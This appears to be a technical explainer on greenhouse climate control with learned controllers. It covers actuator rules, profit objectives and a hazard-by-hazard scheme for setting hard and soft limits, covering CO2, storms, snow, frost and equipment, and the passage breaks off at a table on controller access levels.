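# Hard limits, fallback modes and operator override for learned climate controllers in greenhouses

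## How a greenhouse climate is controlled and where a learned controller comes in

A greenhouse is a transparent building that shelters a crop from the weather and lets a grower adjust the air around it. The enclosure alone lowers light and carbon dioxide (CO2) levels and raises temperature and humidity, according to a teaching text from the University of Arizona. Growers correct for this with heating, vents, screens, lamps and CO2 dosing. In most commercial greenhouses, an on-site computer called the process computer reads the sensors and controls this equipment by fixed rules. The grower chooses the setpoints, which are the target values for these rules.

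Researchers have looked for something better than fixed rules since the early 1990s, because energy is expensive and experienced growers are scarce. A learned controller is software that chooses climate settings using either reinforcement learning (RL) or optimisation over a model whose parameters come wholly or partly from data. RL trains a control policy by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. A learned controller can find savings that no grower has written into a rule. Some of those savings would harm the crop, so it needs limits that fit both the physics of the building and the rules already running in it.

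### Equipment and sensors

A greenhouse has only a few actuators, the devices that change its climate, but most of them affect several quantities at once. Relative humidity in the table is the water vapour in the air as a percentage of the maximum it can hold at that temperature.

| Actuator | Temperature | Relative humidity | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating pipes | Up | Down, though a warmer crop gives off more vapour | No direct effect |
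| Roof vents, open | Down when it is cooler outside | Usually down | Towards the outdoor level |
| Thermal screen, closed | Keeps heat in | Keeps moisture in | Little direct effect |
| Blackout screen, closed | Keeps heat in | Keeps moisture in | Little direct effect |
| Lamps | Up | Mixed: warmer air, but more vapour from the leaves | Down, as the crop photosynthesises |
| Fogging | Down, by evaporation | Up | No direct effect |
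| CO2 dosing | No direct effect | No direct effect | Up |

The usual indoor readings are air temperature, relative humidity, CO2 concentration and the temperature of the heating pipes. A weather station adds solar radiation, outdoor temperature and humidity, and wind speed. *GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024), a simulated tomato greenhouse for training controllers, supplies all of these along with the time, the previous commands and the dry weight of the fruit. The simulator gives the exact dry weight, which a grower has to estimate.

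All the actuators act on the same air, so the right setting for each depends on the others. In *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, Bie, Xu and Wang (2026) reward CO2 dosing only when it is day, there is enough sun, the vents are nearly shut, and CO2 is below its target. Crops don't use the added CO2 at night, and most of it escapes when the vents are open.

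### The rules of the process computer

Greenhouse climate control usually depends on two temperature thresholds. Heating starts when the air temperature falls below the heating line, and the vents open when it rises above the ventilation line. *A Cascaded Economic Model Predictive Control Approach to Greenhouse Climate Control* (Panagopoulos, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) describes this logic, with advice from the greenhouse-technology companies Hoogendoorn and Van der Hoeven.

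Suppose a grower sets the heating line at 15 °C and the ventilation line at 20 °C. Between these lines is the dead band, where temperature triggers neither heating nor ventilation. This keeps the computer from heating and cooling at the same time. Below 15 °C, heating increases in proportion to the shortfall until it reaches full output. The distance from the line to that point is the proportional band. Panagopoulos and colleagues use a band of 6 °C for heating, with a maximum of 150 watts per square metre of floor, so at 12 °C, halfway through the band, the pipes deliver 75 W/m². Ventilation increases in the same way above 20 °C, with a band of 5 °C and a maximum of 7.5 litres of air per second per square metre.

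Humidity has its own threshold. If the grower sets it at 80%, the vents begin to open at 80% humidity and reach full output at 95%. The computer calculates one ventilation demand from temperature and another from humidity, then applies the larger. If each demand rises linearly, 21 °C and 87.5% humidity give 1.5 litres per second for temperature and 3.75 for humidity, so the vents deliver 3.75. CO2 dosing works similarly, starting when the concentration drops below its own threshold.

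Because the vents follow the larger demand, the humidity rule can hold them open on a cold, damp night while the air is below the heating line. The greenhouse then heats and ventilates at once, which is expensive. The dead band does not prevent this because it separates only the two temperature rules. Growers accept the cost because damp air and condensation favour disease, but an optimiser that counts energy and ignores disease would treat it as waste.

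Growers control the climate by adjusting the heating and ventilation lines through the day. *Good humidity control in glasshouses*, from Britain's Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), describes a November day in 2008 at Millbeck Nursery. Before sunrise, the heating line dropped earlier than the ventilation line, so the house cooled on its own and the vents did not release air that the boiler had just warmed. At about 8 am, when a fast rise in temperature could have caused condensation, the two lines were only 1 °C apart. From 10 am, the ventilation line rose to trap heat from the sun, and a humidity correction opened the vents only when the air became too damp.

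Lamps and screens follow similar rules. In GreenLight-Gym, the lamps are on from midnight to 18:00 unless outdoor radiation exceeds 400 W/m² or the forecast total for the day exceeds 10 MJ/m². The thermal screen closes when the outdoor temperature is below 5 °C by day or 10 °C by night. It opens if the greenhouse gets 4 °C too warm or humidity exceeds 85%.

### Model predictive control and reinforcement learning

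Most of these rules respond to the current reading, and none of them balances the price of heat against the value of the crop. Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead and includes this trade-off. It uses a model and a forecast to optimise a plan, applies only the first step, then optimises again.

At six on a February morning, for example, the air might be at 11 °C, with a minimum of 10 °C and sun forecast from nine. The controller uses its model to compare heating plans for the next six hours. The cheapest plan predicted to keep the air above the minimum heats gently now and stops once the sun provides enough warmth. The controller carries out the first 15 minutes of that plan, then measures again at 6:15 and makes a new one, with more heating if the forecast has turned cloudy. Each plan contains 72 numbers, one for each of three actuators at each of 24 quarter-hour steps, and the controller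 uses only the three for the first step.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does its computing before the controller is deployed. In *Reinforcement Learning Versus Model Predictive Control on Greenhouse Climate Control*, Morcego, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 500 simulated days of lettuce growing, with the weather randomly scaled up or down by as much as 30%. After each 15-minute step, the network received a reward for growth and for staying within the climate ranges, minus a penalty for heat, ventilation and CO2 use. Across 48,000 steps, training shifted the network towards commands that led to more reward later. Once trained, the network converts ten numbers, including humidity, outdoor radiation and its own previous commands, directly into settings for CO2, vents and heating, without planning ahead.

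Morcego and colleagues then compared the RL controller with MPC on the same simulated greenhouse. Over a 40-day crop, RL grew more lettuce but earned less, 2.195 Dutch guilders per square metre against 2.504. Both figures include a fixed 1.8 guilders that the price formula credits to every crop. Without it, they are 0.395 and 0.704, a proportionally wider gap. RL took 2.4 seconds to compute three days of control and MPC took 305 seconds, but MPC still needed only about one second per decision, which is fast enough when the controller makes a decision every 15 minutes.

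Computing speed matters more with detailed models. The lettuce model has four states (changing quantities), while the GreenLight tomato model has 27. The greenhouse climate responds within minutes, but a tomato takes 40 to 60 days to develop, so an MPC controller that plans only an hour ahead counts the cost of heating but not the value of the fruit. Van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026), in *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, gave a one-hour MPC controller an RL policy's estimate of what happens after that hour. On 25 weather records not used to train the policy, the combination scored 54% higher than RL alone and 80% higher than MPC alone. Each simulation lasted one day.

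A learned controller of either kind can command the actuators directly, as in most of this research, or it can adjust the heating and ventilation setpoints and leave the process computer to operate the vents and valves. Panagopoulos and colleagues tested the second arrangement in simulation.

### What the controller maximises

The objective is nearly always money. For each time step it is the value of new crop growth, minus the cost of heat, CO2 and, where there are lamps, electricity:

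profit = (crop price × growth) − (heat price × heat) − (CO2 price × CO2) − (electricity price × electricity)

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), who trained an RL controller on the lettuce model, price dry lettuce at €22.29 per kilogram, heat at €0.1281 per kilowatt-hour and CO2 at €0.1906 per kilogram. At those prices, an hour of full heating costs 1.9 cents per square metre, the value of 0.86 grams of dry lettuce, while an hour of full CO2 dosing costs less than a tenth of a cent. Saving money in the lettuce model therefore mostly means using less heat. In a lit tomato greenhouse, electricity may matter more. Under the fixed rules in GreenLight-Gym, the greenhouse lost about €5 per square metre over 60 simulated days, and van Laatum and colleagues suspect the lamps were the cause.

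It is less certain how much a better controller could earn in practice. *Improving the efficiency of greenhouse climate control*, an early study, measured how a grower ran a real lettuce greenhouse and then calculated optimal control for the same weather and prices. It concluded that growers could run their greenhouses considerably more efficiently, but it did not test the optimal control in a greenhouse. The GreenLight-Gym result also favors its learned controllers because, as its developers acknowledge, the rules they beat had not been tuned much.

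### The heat balance of a lettuce greenhouse

Much of this research uses one small model of a winter lettuce greenhouse, from van Henten (1994), in *Greenhouse climate management*. Its heat balance is simple enough to work through by hand. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, it reads:

p₁₆ · dT/dt = Q − (0.001 · p₁₇ · V + p₁₈) · (T − Tₒ) + p₁₉ · S

T is the indoor air temperature and Tₒ the outdoor temperature, both in °C. dT/dt is the rate of change of T in °C per second. Q is the heating power, from 0 to 150 W/m². V is the ventilation rate, from 0 to 7.5 millimetres per second (equivalent to litres per second per square metre). S is solar radiation in W/m². The factor 0.001 converts millimetres to metres.

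| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p₁₆ | 30,000 J/m²/°C | Heat needed to warm the house by one degree |
| p₁₇ | 1,290 J/m³/°C | Heat that a cubic metre of air carries per degree |
| p₁₈ | 6.1 W/m²/°C | Heat loss through the cover per degree of difference |
| p₁₉ | 0.2 | Share of solar radiation that warms the air |

The first term on the right-hand side is heat from the pipes, and the last is heat from the sun. The middle term is heat lost to the outside, which grows with the temperature difference and as the vents open. With the vents shut, the greenhouse loses 6.1 W/m² for each degree of difference. Fully opening them adds 9.7, for a total of about 15.8.

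With no sun, full heating can hold the house 24.6 °C above the outdoor temperature if the vents are shut, but only 9.5 °C above it if they are fully open. Winter sun of 300 W/m² warms a closed, unheated house by almost 10 °C. After a change in heating, the air temperature moves about two thirds of the way to its new value in 82 minutes with the vents shut and 32 minutes with them open.

The model's CO2 balance contains the same ventilation rate, so the effect of CO2 dosing depends strongly on the vents. With the vents fully open at 15 °C, maximum dosing raises the indoor concentration only about 86 parts per million (ppm) above the outdoor level, even if the crop takes up no CO2.

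These numbers are rough because the heat balance leaves out screens, lamps, fogging, wind and the cooling from water evaporating off the leaves. It is good for judging whether a limit is physically achievable, but too crude for setting one to the nearest half degree.

### Four kinds of limit

Limits on a controller differ in what they apply to and in what happens when keeping them costs money.

An **action constraint** limits what the controller may command. Morcego and colleagues allow heating between 0 and 150 W/m² and let it change by at most 15 W/m² per step. A few lines of code can check such a limit before the command leaves the computer.

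A **state constraint** limits the conditions inside the greenhouse. In the same study, the air must stay between 10 and 15 °C at night and between 15 and 20 °C by day. Checking each command on its own cannot guarantee this, because the temperature also depends on the weather and the other actuators. Full heating and fully open vents are each permitted, but with both at once and −5 °C outside, the lettuce house settles at 4.5 °C.

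A **hard limit** must not be breached, even to raise yield or save energy, and something other than the learned controller enforces it. For example, a rule in the process computer closes the vents in a storm, whatever the learned controller has requested.

A **soft constraint** is a limit the controller can break, with a stated penalty in its objective. In GreenLight-Gym, humidity above 85% reduces the reward by an amount that grows with the excess. The controller may still exceed that limit if the heat saved outweighs the penalty. Most RL controllers handle climate limits this way.

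Papers on MPC often use "hard constraint" to mean a limit that the optimiser's plan must not cross. The plan depends on a model and a forecast, and if either is wrong the greenhouse can still cross the limit, so this is not a hard limit as defined above.

### Why an optimiser runs close to its limits

Morcego and colleagues found that both of their controllers held temperature and CO2 near the bottom of the allowed range. The lettuce model's equations explain much of this. At night there is no photosynthesis, and warmth only speeds up respiration, in which the crop burns its own sugars. The respiration rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. Warm nights therefore use heat and reduce dry weight, and the model gives them no benefit until shortly before sunrise. Keeping the greenhouse one degree warmer through forty 13-hour nights, with the heating on throughout and the vents shut, uses 3.2 kilowatt-hours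 per square metre, which costs 41 cents. For comparison, the controllers of Liu and colleagues earned about €3.80 per square metre over a 40-day crop.

On a bright day, the most profitable temperature can be above the maximum limit, just as at night it is below the minimum. Both studies set the maximum at 20 °C, but photosynthesis in the model peaks at about 22.5 °C, and heat from the sun is free.

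Morcego and colleagues found that, with no climate limits, the most profitable strategy over their three-day comparison was to ventilate at full power without heating or adding CO2. It earned 1.894 guilders per square metre, against 1.843 for MPC and 1.788 for RL, but kept temperature and humidity at levels they call very dangerous for the lettuces. Such a short test favours neglect because most of the harm to a crop comes later. The profit formula had no term for that harm, so the climate limits were the only safeguard against it. A controller that runs close to those limits has little margin for a faulty sensor or a wrong forecast.

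## Listing the hazards and setting the hard limits

The profit formula that a learned controller maximises does not account for harm to workers' lungs, snow on the roof or vents frozen to their frames, so the controller will take risks with any of them for a small saving. The grower has to list these hazards separately, and it helps to group them by what could be harmed: people, the structure, the equipment and the crop.

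Each entry must give the hazard's mechanism, the value at which harm begins, who sets that value, the sensor that measures it, and how long the harm takes to occur. It must also give a trigger, which is the reading at which the equipment acts. The trigger must come before the harmful value because sensors lag and motors take time to respond. In *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2025), for example, the MPC controller planned for a maximum humidity of 78% to stay within a limit of 80% when the simulated greenhouse behaved unpredictably.

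### CO2 and flue gases

Growers commonly raise CO2 to about 1,000 ppm, well below the level that harms people. *General hazards of Carbon Dioxide*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives a limit of 5,000 ppm averaged over eight hours. *Carbon dioxide*, from British Columbia's regulator, WorkSafeBC, gives the same figure, adds a short-term limit of 15,000 ppm, and lists 40,000 ppm as immediately dangerous. At 5,000 ppm people can become dizzy or lose coordination, according to the Government of Ontario's *Supplemental carbon dioxide greenhouses*.

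How quickly a dosing valve stuck open makes the air dangerous depends on the greenhouse's air volume and leakage rate. In the Government of Ontario's example greenhouse, with 4 cubic metres of air per square metre of floor, 0.75 kg of CO2 per 100 m² raises the concentration by 1,000 ppm. The highest dosing rate on the same page is 90 kg per hectare per hour, or 0.9 kg per 100 m² per hour. At that rate, with no leakage and no uptake by the crop, the concentration would rise from 1,000 to 5,000 ppm in 3 hours 20 minutes. A typical glasshouse exchanges all its air about once an hour, which would hold the concentration near 1,600 ppm however long the valve stayed open. In a double-glazed house, which may exchange only a quarter of its air per hour, the concentration would pass 5,000 ppm after about 12 hours, so a valve that stuck open in the evening could make the air unsafe by morning.

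A small greenhouse with a large burner leaves far less time. León, Morillas and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing CO2 Enrichment and Air Quality*, ran a propane burner in a plastic module with 20.5 cubic metres of air. The burner makes 780 litres of CO2 an hour, enough to add about 630 ppm a minute. If it failed to switch off at the 1,000 ppm setpoint, the air would reach 5,000 ppm in just over six minutes. Even when the controller worked, CO2 peaked at 1,578 ppm, partly because the sensor took time to respond. A trigger at 4,900 ppm would therefore be too late in such a module.

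Sensor position also matters because CO2 is heavier than air. HSE warns that it can collect in trenches and hollows after a leak, especially when it escapes cold from a pressurised supply. A sensor among the plants could show a normal level while a service pit beside the storage tank fills with gas. Any low space near the tank or its pipes needs its own sensor, with an alarm that people can notice before they go in.

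Many growers get CO2 by burning gas, either in burners inside the greenhouse or in a boiler whose flue gas they pipe in. If the fuel burns incompletely, it also produces carbon monoxide (CO), which is poisonous to people, and ethylene, a plant hormone that ages crops and makes them drop flowers. *Carbon dioxide enrichment*, from the American greenhouse industry association NGMA, lists the usual causes: too little oxygen, unsteady gas pressure, impurities, wind in the burner and clogged gas openings. In the module that León and colleagues monitored, CO rose within 5 to 10 minutes of ignition but stayed below 3 ppm. They cite earlier measurements of 50 to 200 ppm during ignition or poor combustion, and an occupational limit of 25 ppm averaged over eight hours. The limit varies between countries, so the value should come from the national regulator.

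Plants are often more sensitive to air pollutants than people are. Ethylene can damage tomatoes and cucumbers at 0.05 ppm, according to the Government of Ontario, and CO above 50 ppm in the flue gas indicates enough ethylene to cause this damage. Boilers built for CO2 dosing usually stop sending flue gas to the greenhouse when its CO content passes a set level between 6 and 10 ppm. Sulphur dioxide can kill leaf tissue at 0.2 ppm, so the peaks of 0.479 ppm that León and colleagues measured could harm a crop even though they were, as the paper correctly reported, below the occupational limit.

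Nitric oxide is another hazard in greenhouses with a combined heat and power unit (CHP), a gas engine that supplies electricity, heat and CO2. Researchers in the Dutch energy programme Kas als Energiebron measured gases at four nurseries and warned that nitric oxide could endanger workers in winter, when growers ventilate less. A learned controller that saves heat by keeping the vents shut increases that risk. Traditional valves between the flue and the greenhouse leak a few per cent even when closed. The programme's *Checklist CO2dosering grenzen luchtkwaliteit* therefore recommends a valve that closes completely and reports its closed position, with a signal that can block both dosing and the CHP.

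An optimiser might also run a CO2 burner as a cheap heater, because the burner warms the air as well as adding CO2. A cap on burner hours prevents this. The Government of Ontario describes damaged freesias in a greenhouse that got most of its heat from a CO2 burner, and advises against the practice except in emergencies.

### Wind and ice on the vents

Wind pushes on one side of a greenhouse and pulls on the other. According to UConn Extension's *Prepare Your Greenhouses for Weather Events*, an 80 mph (36 m/s) wind exerts a force of 16,000 pounds, the weight of about seven tonnes, on a side wall 3 metres high and 30 metres long. The same wind can lift a plastic tunnel of similar length with a force of 22,000 pounds. If the wind gets inside through an open vent or door, its effective force doubles.

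HortiDaily's *Here's why you should close your windows in case of storm* advises growers to close every vent in a storm. Dutch growers used to leave the vents on the sheltered side open by 3 to 5 cm to relieve the pressure, and the insurer Hagelunie paid the research institute TNO to check this rule. TNO found that a modern greenhouse is stronger with its vents closed, because an open vent breaks the structural connection across the roof and is more likely to bend and break the glass. The sheltered side can also change, since storm winds may turn by 30° within an hour. In a large greenhouse, a grower who still wants pressure relief can open vents about 5 cm on the sheltered side, but only more than 30 metres from the exposed wall.

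The trigger speed depends on the building. The old Dutch rule applied above force 8 on the Beaufort scale, which begins at about 17 m/s. A controller for a plastic greenhouse in southern Spain, described later in this section, closes the vents at 8 m/s. Wind force grows with the square of speed, so the force at the Dutch threshold is about four and a half times as great. The builder or insurer should set the trigger speed. It must be low enough to allow for the time the vents take to close, about five minutes in the Spanish greenhouse, because the wind may keep rising while they do. The Dutch insurer Interpolis (2019) tells growers to check every year that the storm setting closes all the vents.

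Ice on the vents needs a separate rule. If a vent has frozen to its frame, a single command to open it can make the motor break the glass or its own drive. The process computer's humidity rule makes this likely because it opens the vents on cold, damp nights, and a learned controller will do the same when drying the air.

*Tips for limiting frost damage to the greenhouse*, by the horticultural supplier Royal Brinkman, suggests setting the computer to open the vents only when it is at least 3 to 4 °C outside. It also recommends keeping the air above the screen warmer than 4 °C, particularly in the early morning, because its temperature is a good guide to that of the roof. The insurer Avéro Achmea (2022) adds that growers should leave the process computer's frost protection on so that it cannot open a frozen vent by itself. While this protection is active, the learned controller has to manage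 humidity with heat alone.

### Snow and the screens

A thermal screen saves heat by keeping it away from the roof, but heat has to reach the roof to melt snow. UMass Amherst's *Energy and Shade Screen Systems for Greenhouses* puts the saving at 30 to 50% of heating costs, so a controller that minimises cost will tend to keep the screen closed on a cold, snowy night.

CEN's *EN 13031-2:2024* (2024), the European standard for greenhouses open to the public, lets designers plan for a smaller snow load than on an unheated roof if heating will melt the snow. The air just under the roof must then stay well above 5 °C, for example at 12 °C or 18 °C, until the snow has gone. The vents should be closed and the screens open while the snow melts, or else the designer must include the screens in the calculation. The greenhouse counts as heated only if an automatic back-up can take over before the air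 falls below 5 °C, and it should also have a warning system and emergency power. CEN's *EN 13031-1:2019* (2019), for commercial production greenhouses, also has a section on controlled heating and snow. A grower needs to ask the builder whether the roof relies on heating and, if so, what temperature it requires.

The standard's formula shows how much difference a screen makes. Heat reaches the bottom of the snow at a rate of U₀ watts per square metre of roof for each degree that the air inside is above freezing, where

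U₀ = 1 / (1/U − 0.04 + R)

U is the ordinary heat transmittance of the roof, and R is the insulation that a closed screen adds. The 0.04 removes the resistance between the outer surface and the outdoor air, because the snow melts at that surface. One example is single glass with a U of 5.8 W/m²/°C, air at 18 °C, and a screen that would cut the roof's ordinary heat loss by 40%.

| Screen | U₀ (W/m²/°C) | Heat to the snow (W/m²) | Snow melted (kg/m² per hour) |
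|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 7.6 | 136 | 1.5 |
| Closed | 4.0 | 73 | 0.8 |

Whether this is enough depends on the snow. According to RNGR, a network for American plant nurseries, melting an inch (2.5 cm) of snow an hour takes about 200 W/m² (62 Btu per square foot each hour) for dry snow and 790 W/m² (250 Btu) for wet snow. Dry snow falling at this rate adds 2.1 kg/m² an hour, of which about 70% melts with the screen open and less than 40% with it closed. Wet snow adds 8.5 kg/m² an hour, far more than can melt with the screen in either position. Without any melting, it would reach 15 pounds per square foot (73 kg/m²) in under nine hours. In *Preparing Production Structures for Extreme Weather Conditions*, Ying and Rudolph (2026) advise growers in Kentucky to design for at least this load.

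The University of Kentucky advises growers with glasshouses to open the screens before snow starts, so that the snow melts as it lands. Once snow builds up, it insulates the roof, although the layer touching the glass keeps melting. UMass Amherst's *Reducing storm damage to your greenhouses* recommends turning on the heat several hours before the storm, with enough capacity to hold 60 °F (about 16 °C). The University of Vermont suggests setting the thermostat to at least 70 °F (21 °C) when heavy snow is expected, since the extra fuel costs less than a collapsed greenhouse. The trigger should therefore use the snow forecast as well as a precipitation detector and the outdoor temperature. A thermometer above the screen shows whether the heat is reaching the roof.

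When a screen opens, cold air that has collected above it falls onto the crop and can wet the plants, according to Kas als Energiebron's *Homogener klimaat in kassen*. HortiDaily's *Greenhouse damage or crop damage* reports that Ton Habraken, of the screen manufacturer Svensson, thinks a screen need not open fully to melt snow, while Annemiek Bosma, who teaches growers energy-saving methods, warns that opening it fully harms growing conditions. Hagelunie acknowledges the dilemma. The formula suggests that Habraken could be right for light snow on a strong roof, but the roof's designer should make that judgement. Until the designer has done so, the safer hard limit is a fully open screen. Warming the pipes before the screen opens reduces the shock to the crop.

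### Equipment

Equipment limits come mostly from the manual or the installer, because they differ from machine to machine. A boiler that switches on and off every few minutes wears out sooner, so it needs a minimum run time and a minimum rest time. Some boilers also corrode if the returning water is too cool, because moisture from the flue gas condenses inside them. High-pressure sodium lamps have to cool before they can restart. Heating pipes have a maximum temperature to protect the system and any leaves or hands that touch the pipes.

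Frost can damage the heating system as well as the crop. A controller that shuts off a heating circuit to save energy could let the water in an exposed section freeze. Setting a minimum flow or return water temperature prevents this. Royal Brinkman calls the return water temperature the most important measurement for preventing frost damage to the heating system, and recommends an alarm on it.

Electrical load changes fastest. Lamps drawing 100 W per square metre use a megawatt over one hectare. If a learned controller turns them on when electricity is cheap, while pumps and other machines are also running, the total load may exceed what the connection can carry. The main breaker then trips, stopping the pumps that circulate hot water as well as the lamps, and in winter the greenhouse can drop below freezing within hours. The process computer should compare the total load with the connection's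 rating and, if the load is too high, switch off lamps first.

Research on learned controllers usually accounts for equipment wear by limiting how fast commands can change. In the tomato simulations of van Laatum and colleagues, a command could change by no more than 10% of its maximum per step. This limit protects motors and keeps the climate steady, but it could be dangerous in a storm. At one step every 15 minutes, a fully open vent would take two and a half hours to close. The storm rule must therefore bypass the rate limit.

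### Frost, heat and wet leaves

Frost kills tomato plants, and the heat balance in the previous section gives an estimate of how long they have after the heating fails. Suppose the greenhouse is at 15 °C on a night of −5 °C when the boiler stops. With the vents shut, the air falls to 5 °C in 57 minutes and to freezing in just under two hours. With the vents stuck fully open, it reaches 5 °C in 22 minutes and freezing in 44. Heat stored in the soil and pipes would slow the fall somewhat. A back-up that starts at 5 °C, the temperature in the snow standard, still has time to save the crop if it starts automatically.

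A hard limit also depends on an accurate sensor reading. The Dutch trade magazine Boom in Business describes an insurance claim for 130,000 plants, with an insured value in the hundreds of thousands, in a cold store that had a climate computer, as a greenhouse would. The store was between −0.4 and −0.6 °C, cold enough to freeze the plants, but the computer showed a different temperature. The installer admitted that nobody had matched the thermostat to the computer or entered the difference between them as a correction. A comparison with an independent thermometer would have revealed the error, and any sensor that triggers a hard limit should get the same check at least once a year.

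Greenhouse crops are at high risk of heat stress above 35 °C, according to Ying and Rudolph. A tomato grower in winter will rarely see that temperature unless the wind rule shuts the vents on a sunny day. With 20 °C outside and 600 W/m² of sun, the closed lettuce house would warm from 25 °C to 35 °C in about an hour and a half. This estimate is pessimistic because real plants cool the air by evaporation. Closing a shade screen or dimming the lamps would slow the warming.

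Water condenses on a leaf when the leaf is colder than the dew point, the temperature at which the air can hold no more vapour. At 18 °C and 80% humidity the dew point is 14.5 °C, so a leaf stays dry unless it is 3.5 °C colder than the air. At 90% the margin is only 1.7 °C, and a thick tomato fruit, which warms slowly after sunrise, can easily be that much colder than the air. With a humidity limit alone, the controller will miss some wet mornings and ventilate needlessly on others. A better limit is to keep the coldest leaf or fruit at least one degree above the dew point, with an infrared thermometer measuring the crop's temperature.

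A fungus needs hours of moisture to infect a leaf. A short breach may do no harm once, but it may start an outbreak if it recurs every morning for a week. The record should therefore count hours of wetness as well as the number of breaches.

### Deciding which limits are hard

If every limit were hard, the learned controller would have little to do, and the limits would often require a climate that the greenhouse cannot deliver. Which limits should be hard depends on whether the harm reaches people or the building, whether it is irreversible, and whether it arrives faster than a person can respond.

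Any limit that protects people or the building should be hard. A limit that protects only the crop or a machine should be hard if crossing it would cause irreversible harm before somebody could stop it. All other limits can be soft, with a penalty in the controller's objective and an alarm for the grower.

Frost needs a hard limit under this test, because somebody has to hear the alarm, drive to the greenhouse, find the fault and restore the heat in less than two hours. High humidity needs only a soft limit, because the grower has the rest of the day to correct it. For heat above 35 °C, the type of limit depends on who is there. Such heat arrives in daytime, when staff can usually act within an hour, but the limit should be hard in a greenhouse that stands empty at weekends. The University of Vermont similarly favours automation because it may react to temperature, wind and rain faster than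 a grower can.

Wear on a boiler or vent motor also calls for a soft limit, because it builds up over months. But a minimum rest time has few drawbacks and is easy to check, so most growers can enforce one as a hard limit.

A hard limit also has to be possible to keep. No controller can guarantee that the air will never fall below 5 °C, because the heating may be too weak on a very cold night. The process computer can instead be required to close the vents and turn the heating fully on whenever the air falls below 5 °C. In the lettuce model, full heating can hold the air 24.6 °C above the outdoor temperature, so this rule works down to about −20 °C outside. Each hard limit can be checked this way if it is written as a trigger and an action.

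Enforcing one limit strictly can also worsen control of another variable. *Data-Driven Greenhouse Climate Regulation in Lettuce Cultivation* (2025) compared conventional MPC with controllers that predict the climate using neural networks. The conventional controller never breached its night temperature limits but controlled humidity worse. The neural controllers breached the temperature limits moderately without necessarily losing money. This supports treating ordinary night temperature limits as soft. It does not support relaxing a frost limit, because the harm from doing so would not appear in a season without frost.

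### A vent controller with hard and soft limits

Fink, Daniels and colleagues (2025) sort their controller's limits in much this way in *Learning-based model identification for greenhouse climate control*. They used data from an 877 m² plastic greenhouse in Almería, in southern Spain. It has roof and side vents but no heating, so the vents have to manage both temperature and humidity. The researchers had 81 days of measurements from October to December, of which they used 73 to train and validate two neural networks and kept eight for testing.

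The smaller network predicts how temperature and humidity will change over the next ten minutes. The controller, a form of model predictive control (MPC), applies it 30 times in a row to predict five hours ahead, then chooses the vent openings predicted to keep the climate closest to the target. In the tests, the larger network simulates the greenhouse in 30-second steps.

Two limits are hard. The vents must stay between 0 and 100% open, and they must be closed when the wind exceeds 8 m/s. The second appears in the optimisation as an equation:

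u · max(v − 8, 0) = 0

Here u is the vent opening and v is the forecast wind speed in m/s. Below 8 m/s the second factor is zero, so any opening satisfies the equation. At 10 m/s the second factor is 2, so the only solution is u = 0.

Fink and colleagues made the limits on temperature and humidity soft because the greenhouse is poorly insulated and the weather can push both outside any range they might choose. The target temperature follows a smooth curve from 18 °C at midnight to 28 °C at noon. One penalty applies when the temperature strays more than 5 °C from the target, and another when humidity leaves the range from 50 to 90%. They also penalised changes in the vent opening, to spare the motors.

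Over four sunny days in simulation, the daytime temperature was on average 1.1 °C from its target when the vents were partly open. Humidity stayed within its range 81.4% of the time. Most of the breaches were short dry spells during the day, when the controller prioritized temperature. In a second run with a constant target of 25 °C, the wind limit took priority over the soft temperature limit on one sunny day, closing the vents and leaving the greenhouse too warm for a while.

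The networks' errors are another reason to keep the climate limits soft, because a strict limit on a very inaccurate prediction would offer little protection. The smaller network was wrong by 0.08 °C on average when predicting one step ahead. But when both networks ran for several days on their own predictions, the errors at times exceeded 5 °C and 20 percentage points of humidity.

The wind limit can miss a gust, because the equation uses forecast wind and the controller plans only every ten minutes. Fink and colleagues leave such cases to a safety layer within the controller. Their simulated forecast was the recorded weather with small random errors, so the tests provide little evidence of how the limit would perform in a storm that the forecast missed. In a real greenhouse, the process computer should close the vents based on its own wind sensor, whatever the optimiser has planned.

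### Limits for a winter tomato house

The table applies the test to an imaginary hectare of single glass in February. The greenhouse has a thermal screen, lamps, and a gas boiler that provides both heat and CO2. Its roof design relies on heat to melt snow, and nobody is on site at night. The CO2 and wind limits are examples. The 2,000 ppm CO2 trigger is twice the usual dosing target, so reaching it almost certainly means a fault. At 15 m/s, the vents start closing before the wind reaches force 8. The night minimum of 16 °C is a placeholder for the grower's preference.

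| Hazard | Trigger and action | Sensor | Time to harm | Who sets the value | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2, people | 2,000 ppm: stop dosing, sound alarm | CO2 sensors at crop height and in low spaces | Hours in the house, minutes in a pit | Safety regulator, with a margin | Hard |
| CO and ethylene | 10 ppm CO in flue gas: close the CO2 valve | CO sensor in the flue | Minutes | Boiler installer | Hard |
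| Storm | 15 m/s: close all vents, ignoring rate limits | Wind sensor on the roof | Minutes | Builder and insurer | Hard |
| Ice on vents | Below 4 °C outside: keep vents shut | Outdoor and above-screen thermometers | One motor movement | Vent supplier | Hard |
| Snow | Snow due or falling: open screen, shut vents, hold 18 °C under the roof | Forecast, precipitation detector, above-screen thermometer | Under nine hours in heavy wet snow | Structural designer | Hard |
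| Electrical overload | 90% of the connection's rating: switch off lamps | Power meter | Seconds to minutes | Electrician and grid operator | Hard |
| Hot pipes | Maximum in the manual: close the mixing valve | Pipe thermometer | Minutes | Heating installer | Hard |
| Frost | 5 °C inside: shut vents, start full back-up heating | Two indoor thermometers | About an hour from 5 °C to freezing | Grower and crop adviser | Hard |
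| Heat | 32 °C inside: penalty and alarm, with staff present | Indoor thermometers | One to two hours | Grower and crop adviser | Soft |
| Wet leaves | Crop less than 1 °C above the dew point: penalty, count the hours | Infrared thermometer, humidity sensor | Hours to days | Grower and crop adviser | Soft |
| Cool nights | Below 16 °C: penalty | Indoor thermometers | Days | Grower | Soft |

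## Choosing what the learned controller may command

Hard limits are easier to enforce if the learned controller has few ways to break them. A grower can give it one of three levels of access. With advisory access, the controller recommends settings and a person enters them. With setpoint access, it sends targets, such as the temperatures at which heating and ventilation start, to the process computer, which operates the equipment by its own rules. With actuator access, it commands the vents, valves, screens and lamps directly.

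| Access | What moves the equipment | When the learned controller stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
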